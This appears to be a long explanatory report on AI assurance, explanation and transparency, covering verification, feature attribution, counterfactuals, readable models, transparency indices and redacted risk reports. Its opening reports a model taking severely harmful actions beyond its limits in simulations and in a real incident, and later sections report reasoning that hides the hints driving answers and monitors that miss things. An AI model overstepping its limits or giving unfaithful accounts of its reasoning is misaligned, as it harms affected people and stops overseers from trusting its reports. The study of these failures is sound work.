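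A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A designer who had tested the reminder only in the first position would have predicted that the model would usually obey it. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, and nobody can test every instruction at every distance in a run that long.

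Anthropic had some warning of this type of behaviour, since it had described milder cases of recklessness and self-serving reasoning in earlier system cards. But its audits did not reveal that a model's behaviour would be this extreme, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its limits.

More of the usual tests might not have helped. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. The behaviour was rare because the situation that led to it was rare, and when a later simulation recreated that situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful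 action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Searching for unusual situations is therefore more productive than repeating familiar ones, although testers have to imagine the unusual ones first.

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model also thought something about the situation was fake, which was correct in the simulation. So even after months of investigation, the company can describe well what its models do in one reconstructed situation, but it can't give customers a failure rate they could use. Even if a future model completes 150 such runs without a harmful action, the upper bound on its rate of harmful runs in that simulation will still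 be 2 per cent.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The test results had correctly favored the other version, but they weren't precise enough to outweigh the employees' preference.

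Mythos 5 caused a separate incident at AISI, which had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) simulated that incident and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, so the problem isn't confined to one configuration error or one developer.

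### What designers can promise

AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. IEEE had expected this ten years earlier. But designers can sometimes guarantee something about part of a system.

Mathematical proof works for small networks. Take a component with one input x between 0 and 1, which calculates

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h − x

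A simple method follows the range of possible values through each step. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h lies between 0 and 1, and y must lie between −1 and 1. This bound holds for every input, including untested ones, but it is wider than the true range of y, which is −0.5 to 0, because the method treats h and x as if they could vary separately. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer until the guaranteed range is too wide to be useful.

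An exact method considers two cases for each "max" unit, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues applied a more efficient form of this method to experimental networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 such units, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, but their program ruled out most of them without checking each one. It proved that some safety properties held for every input in a given range, and it found inputs that violated others. No one can do this for a language model with billions of parameters.

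Someone also has to write the property down in mathematical form. This is easy for "the brake command never exceeds the maximum" but not for "the network recognises every pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Ordinary code around a large model is often an easier source of guarantees. The shop's payment service refuses to let the agent refund more than £100 at a time. With 2,000 conversations a day and one refund in each, the agent could still give away £200,000 in a day, so the shop might add a daily limit of £3,000. This limit applies however the agent goes wrong, including after an update or when customers cheat. It doesn't make any single refund correct, and it may delay some honest ones on a busy day. It also works only if it is in place. In Anthropic's exercises, the lack of an internet connection should have been this kind of guarantee, but a configuration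 error removed it.

Designers can also make a system's behavior easier to predict by narrowing its conditions of use. SMIRK's developers, for example, limited it to clear daylight on single-lane country roads. The shop could restrict its agent to single-item orders from the last 90 days and pass everything else to a human. Its 500 tests would then cover the remaining cases far more densely. However, something more reliable than the agent must enforce the restriction, and the agent becomes less useful. Companies that build products on general-purpose models can restrict use in this way, but the companies that sell those models hardly can, because customers pay for models that can do almost anything.

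A staged release deals with the problem that tests may not resemble real use. The shop could let the agent handle 1 per cent of conversations for 15 days, then 10 per cent, and then all of them, continuing only while it sees no serious failures:

| Stage | Conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of customers | 300 | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
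| All | 30,000 | 0.01 per cent |

The results of each stage give a limit on how many failures to expect in the next. After 300 clean conversations, the shop should expect at most about 30 failures among the next 3,000. If those are also clean, it should expect at most about 30 among the next 30,000. If the shop had started with everyone, a failure rate of 1 per cent would have meant 300 failures in the same 15 days.

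These trials use real customers, who suffer from any failures and should be able to have them corrected. The shop also has to notice the failures, and a clerk took a week to spot the wrong refund of 1 March. A six-week trial also won't cover every condition. For example, one that runs from March to mid-April will miss the Christmas rush.

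## Can a system's account of its own behaviour be trusted?

Tests miss some failures, so guidelines also ask for the reasons behind a decision after it is made. When the fictional furniture shop's agent wrongly refunded £85 on 1 March, it recorded as its reason that the customer had returned her chair within 60 days. That reason fits the expired Christmas policy in the log. But the agent might have paid because the customer sounded upset, and then written a reason that matched the nearest policy.

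An account is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it reports what produced the output. A reader can judge plausibility from the account alone, but to judge faithfulness she has to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes too. For example, an agent might record a Christmas policy as its reason for making a payment. If an investigator reruns the conversation without the policy and the agent still pays, the recorded reason was wrong, even if it was plausible.

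A printout of every multiplication in a large model would be a faithful account of its behaviour, but a useless one. The "why" levels of IEEE 7001 call for an answer that a care home resident can understand, and Winfield and colleagues also want that answer to be honest. Designers can try to produce such an answer in several ways.

### Models simple enough to read

The surest way to get a faithful account is to use a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. This is the whole model:

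- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in the data. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

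share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Without the second term, the algorithm could keep adding rules until nobody could follow the list.

In this model the explanation and the computation are the same thing. A man of 19 can see that his age and sex decided the prediction, and his lawyer can object to the use of sex. Rudin reports that the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Long forms also invite typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

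1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73 per cent

compared with 3 per cent for a form with three entries.

A readable model can still mislead people who take it for a theory of crime. It predicts arrests, and a person's number of prior offences depends partly on how often the police patrolled their street. Models also quickly become hard to understand as they grow. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, so a list of 200 rules can be inspected but is not much easier to understand than a neural network.

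### Scores for each input

If a model is too complex to read, developers often apply a separate method afterwards, called feature attribution, that scores each input for its influence on the output. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a formula from game theory. Other methods calculate gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

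Attribution can expose crude shortcuts. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the X-ray machine, not the patient. She accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. Similarly, a map of influential pixels might have shown that the hypothetical emergency brake was responding to shadows instead of pedestrians.

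However, different methods answer different questions. Take a lender that calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

with income in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed one payment scores 8 − 3 = 5. A method that reports gradients ranks missed payments as more important, because 3 is larger than 2. A method that multiplies each gradient by the input ranks income as more important, because 8 is larger than 3. Both calculations are correct. The gradient shows what one more unit would change, and the product shows how much each input contributes compared with zero. An applicant who is told only the "most important factor" can't tell which question the lender asked.

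Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen the same bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 highest-scored words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of an image (a rank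 correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and some of it is harmless because the methods measure different things. More worryingly, in 86 per cent of responses to a separate online study, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. A lender could therefore run all six methods and send the applicant the least embarrassing result.

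*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would remove the lender's choice, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Rudin objects that a simple copy of a complex model can match its outputs while using quite different inputs. In US data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a copy that uses race could closely reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would call such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

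A summary can still be important. Kroll (2018) points out in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the same investigation revealed a real disparity, with COMPAS wrongly rating black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. A court should know about this disparity whatever its cause, but it would need a different remedy if the software used race directly.

### A counterfactual for a refused loan

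A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank calculates

score = income − 2 × debt − 8 × area − 10

with money in thousands of pounds. "Area" is 1 if the applicant lives where many past borrowers defaulted, and 0 otherwise. The bank lends if the score is at least zero. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and lives in one of those areas scores

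30 − 16 − 8 − 10 = −4

and the bank refuses her. At least three changes would have got her the loan:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| She owes £2,000 less | 30 − 12 − 8 − 10 = 0 |
| She earns £4,000 more | 34 − 16 − 8 − 10 = 0 |
| She lives in another area | 30 − 16 − 0 − 10 = 4 |

The bank will probably tell the applicant that she would have qualified with £2,000 less debt. That is true, and it gives her something to aim for. The bank can find such a change by trying different inputs, without understanding the model or revealing its formula. An auditor can check the claim by running the model again, which makes it easier to test than most other explanations.

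But the letter leaves out that an applicant with the same income and debt in another area would have got the loan. If the use of postcodes is unfair, she needs this fact to complain. A bank that offers counterfactuals should therefore include those about things applicants can't reasonably change.

The advice also assumes that nothing else changes. If she sells her car to pay off £2,000 and then loses £3,000 a year because she can't get to evening shifts, her new score is 27 − 12 − 8 − 10 = −3, and the bank refuses her again. The bank may also have retrained the model before she reapplies. Rudin points out that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the model lacks information about an applicant's life that a human would want to weigh.

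### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can produce text that looks much more like a person's reasons. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the written steps can affect the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that the steps never mention.

Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that an expert favours C. The hint presumably changed the answer, so a faithful account should mention it. The researchers counted

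faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers switched to the hinted option

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Anthropic also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

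Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers in 41,832 runs. Individual models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so low faithfulness isn't inevitable. Rates also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging 53.9 per cent of hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5 per cent of those that appealed to consistency.

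In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The furniture shop's customers see only the answer. An investigator may learn much more from the reasoning, provided that the supplier makes it available and the shop stores it.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a small gap between two models may reflect the choice of method.

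*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence. Its experiments used small models, but the distinction between a false account and an incomplete one is fair. But an omission can be just as bad for the person affected. If a recruiter's note that an applicant was "too old" tipped a hiring model's decision, and the model wrote only about her short work history, its account might be true in every word and still badly mislead her.

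In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the part they altered. Young cites work on Claude models in which the effect of these changes varied a lot from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments that used models' internal activity to show that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

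An investigator can still use the reasoning as a source of leads. If the agent had written "this policy has expired, but the customer is angry", the shop would know where to look. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, and it may become weaker still. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

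### Looking inside the computation

Researchers can also examine what a model computes instead of relying on its own account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The team therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas.

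For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features influence which others and draw the result as a diagram. They then test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a diagram alone, because they changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

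They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when asked how, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Inside the model, the team found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

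The model clearly explained a correct way to add the numbers, but it had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Its explanation can therefore differ from its method without any deception. An AI customer-service agent could likewise give a sensible reason for a refund that wasn't its actual reason, since its training data contains many such reasons.

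Internal inspection has serious limits. The team got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and people have to decide what each feature means. In one medical example, the model suggested asking a patient about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

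Anthropic has since examined models' internal activity in its audits, for instance to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested affected its choices. This method suits a developer with a specific question and plenty of time. The furniture shop can't inspect a model that runs on its supplier's computers, and nobody could do this analysis for every refund.

### Better decisions or more confidence?

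Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written descriptions and X-rays. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers made some models systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

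| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0 per cent without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, which should have revealed the bias. But the heat maps helped clinicians recover only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A hospital could not have relied on these explanations to catch a faulty model.

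Readable models don't guarantee better judgement either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This counts against Rudin's expectation that readable models make errors easier to find, although her argument mainly concerns experts with time to study a model.

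Explanations can also make people agree with a system more often without making their decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested this by having people classify reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI system's help. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did no better than people who saw only the answer and the system's confidence in it. Kroll anticipated this problem, noting that a computer that explains its correct answers also explains its wrong ones, and that people already tend to trust a machine's output.

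Explanations seem to help most when checking them is easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people were less likely to accept the system's wrong answers. By that standard, "refunded under Christmas returns, version 3, order placed 8 January" is a good explanation for the shop's clerk because she can open the policy and see the error in seconds, whereas "the customer met our criteria" would give her nothing to check.

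### Should high-stakes systems use only readable models?

Rudin concludes that designers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main evidence is that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of prior offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

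She suggests banning the deployment of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

Others doubt that choosing a readable model has so few drawbacks. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) states that designers must trade accuracy against explainability, because more accurate advanced systems are becoming harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* also describes trade-offs, but adds that people may overestimate the problem of opacity. Rudin herself concedes that deep learning performs much better on images, that readable models take more expertise to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

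COMPAS is also a weaker comparison than it first appears, because it isn't a machine learning model and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The fact that three rules can match it is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula, but it provides little evidence about tasks such as reading a letter, where no readable model comes close to a language model.

Many systems can combine the two. In the fictional hiring tool, the small model that calculates the score could be a points system that gives, for example, one point for each year of shop work. The language model would remain opaque, but a recruiter could compare the facts it extracted with the form. If the tool overlooked a job in a two-column CV, she would see "previous jobs: 0" and correct it. Rudin's weaker rule would give the company a reason to try this, and it seems a modest requirement for selling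 software that ranks people.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll thinks trying to explain single outputs often misses the point. People choose a system's purpose, data and tests, so they must have had some reason to think it was good enough to use. He would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know the system meets the requirements in practice. Explanations of a mechanism risk being "just-so" stories that lend credibility to a bad design.

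One of his examples is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. An explanation that an applicant's shabby coat lowered her score could be accurate. But clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would have rejected the model before it scored her. Similarly, if the hiring tool's makers trained it on past interview invitations, a one-line record of that choice would explain more about its treatment of older applicants than attribution scores would.

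Kroll also warns that individual explanations can hide a pattern. A hundred rejected older applicants might each receive a sensible reason without learning that the tool misses people their age more often. Only someone who measures the results for the whole group can find that out.

Kroll wrote in 2018 that a failure to reproduce a computer's output is a design choice, and later work supports him, since Thinking Machines has made a language model's answers reproducible. But he also claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues, who work for the company that built the model they studied, write that the mechanisms of language models are mostly unknown, so developers can't yet choose to explain them fully. Kroll's argument is strongest when applied to whether developers sell a model for decisions about jobs and loans, because they do control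 that choice.

Design records also don't explain individual decisions. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people harmed by an algorithm's decision can't meaningfully contest it or obtain redress if they can't understand how the algorithm works. An applicant who learns that the tool misses 18 per cent of suitable older people still doesn't know whether she is one of them. To find out, she needs an account of her own case, even if only a list of the facts the tool extracted from her form.

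### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They object to the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Published model weights are a counterexample, because people can inspect them without understanding how the model works.

Felzmann and colleagues also point out that a duty to disclose treats information as something that already exists and only needs releasing, with little attention to who selected it. The bank's letter to the refused borrower, for example, disclosed a true fact about its model, but the bank chose which of three true facts to disclose. *Transparent to whom* adds that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, so even a complete disclosure achieves little if its readers can't or won't question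 it.

Felzmann and colleagues accept much of this but still argue for transparency. They propose nine principles for building it into a system from the start, with particular audiences in mind. They also distinguish transparency, which only supplies information, from accountability, which requires somebody who can use it to question the people responsible, pass judgement and impose consequences.

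Transparency may not be enough for accountability, but accountability is hard to achieve without it. A court can't order a remedy for a fault that nobody has diagnosed. Winter (2026) similarly argues in *Suspicious Minds* that newer AI systems undermine accountability when people can't monitor them. The benefit recipients in Idaho had both an examination that found the formula's errors and a judge who could rule against the state. A job applicant who learns that the tool overlooked her last job also needs someone at the supermarket with the authority to put her back on the list.

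## Do organisations comply, and what stands in the way?

A rejected job applicant can appeal to someone with authority only if the employer has told her that software was involved and has kept the records. It is hard to establish how often organisations do either. No one inspects compliance with most ethics guidelines, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who look for published documents and count how many are missing.

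### Scores for model developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much computing power it used in the final training run, and another for publishing a log of changes to the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

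| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of published material | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 |

The method changed each time, so the large rise in these averages in 2024 and the fall that followed are not reliable measures of how much companies' openness changed. Much of the rise came from asking companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Companies had evidently withheld some of this information only because nobody had asked for it.

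The index's overall average fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, while the average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The other four companies in the 2025 edition were new to the index and scored poorly. The researchers also rewrote the indicators in 2025, and some now require more specific answers, such as a model's five largest sources of licensed data. For six companies, the researchers had to find the information themselves, so they may have missed things the companies would have pointed out.

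Harder questions could explain some or all of those 6 points. The researchers could check this by also scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators, though the project already took them a year. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

Most companies publish test results, but none has adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests. This is the worst gap for anyone trying to predict how a model will behave, because a model trained on the test questions can do well on them and much worse on a customer's.

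The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documentation before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Both explanations are plausible, but 13 companies are too few to test them. The index also awards points for disclosing information, whether or not it is true.

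### Model cards and agents

Smaller developers mostly publish their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share one. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the site. Developers had filled in the section on training in about 74 per cent of the cards, but the section on limitations in only 17 per cent and the one on evaluation in 15 per cent.

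This may be partly because Hugging Face's software can write much of the training section automatically, whereas someone has to test a model to discover its limitations. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. Developers who want users therefore have some reason to write a good card, even though nobody requires it.

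AI agents are also poorly documented. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, or 15 per cent, and the gaps were concentrated in safety. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the model's developer may never have tested it with the agent's tools.

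### When silence proves nothing

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

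The 95 per cent of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called their result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these is true.

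The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. But the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies for a report published in December 2025 and found at least 17 potential cases.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments have had to complete it since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records in January that year. Calculating a compliance rate would also require a list of all the tools in use.

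Both governments could fix part of the problem by requiring a nil return, a signed public statement that an organisation has no system covered by the rules. This would take an honest organisation almost no effort. An organisation that has covered systems but now stays silent would have to either publish its records or make a false statement that a former employee could expose.

### What a reviewer saw that the public couldn't

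Checking a document's accuracy requires comparing it with evidence that the organisation holds. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic, including for the company's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In that report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low. The public version omits some passages that METR could read.

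In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 public pages would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to tell.

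*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second difference between the two versions, concerning how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its private central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

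The phrase "not yet by a factor of two" was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

In both cases, the withheld material made the picture less favourable. That doesn't prove Anthropic withheld it for that reason, and the company let METR publish both findings. But readers of a redacted document still have good reason to assume the full version would be less reassuring.

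A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but find the evidence inadequate to establish it, as METR (2026) did in May with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report. A certificate that recorded only a "pass" would have hidden the problem with the evidence.

METR went further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that from August to October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, time with researchers, and internal measurements of training, though METR did not try the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

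Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published figures show that test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before in METR's main analysis, and 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about task difficulty. Outside readers can't check how far the redacted evidence justifies settling on a figure of two.

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Any company that hires a reviewer could grant the same right to disclose redactions without revealing confidential information.

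### Trade secrets

Anthropic, quoted by METR, said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is reasonable, because a rival that learned which training change produced an improvement could copy it.

However, organisations can keep information from rivals without keeping it from everyone. Under tiered access, the public might see a system's error rates, customers might see its instructions, and auditors might see its data and internal tests under a duty of confidentiality. For example, Anthropic gave METR (2026) five passages that it had redacted from the public version of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Act similarly gives authorities a much fuller file than deployers receive and requires the authorities to protect trade secrets.

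A British parliamentary committee is testing how far AI companies will accept confidential disclosure. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, its chair, Byrne (2026), asked Anthropic on 4 December for a confidential copy of METR's full report, after the company had declined an earlier request on commercial grounds. He argues that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential.

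His argument is sound, although every extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. The committee would also need expert help, because even METR's and Anthropic's researchers saw several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

Courts can do the same for individuals. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the credit company considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to show that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests and decide the matter.

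Much of what designers should disclose would be of little use to rivals. If the maker of the fictional hiring tool reveals that the tool misses 18 per cent of suitable applicants aged 50 or over, they learn nothing about how to build one. IBM's 95 points also suggest that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose main product is a leading model.

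### Security

Disclosing some information would help attackers. If the furniture shop published the exact wording that its agent accepts as proof of damage, dishonest customers would copy it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that some weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring appear only in the unredacted report. Language models are also trained on public text, so a published description of what a monitor misses could end up in the training data of the next model it is used to monitor.

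Computer security has a workable answer to part of this problem. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the manufacturer, allow a fixed time for the repair, often 90 days, and then publish the details. Because the secrecy is temporary, the manufacturer can't use it to avoid the repair.

If a weakness in monitoring cannot be fixed quickly, the company has to keep the details secret for longer. It can still tell the public that the weakness exists and roughly how serious it is, and let a reviewer confirm this. Security does not justify hiding ordinary error rates. Nobody can attack a hiring tool by knowing that it overlooks jobs in two-column CVs, although applicants could use that information to choose a better layout.

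### Cost

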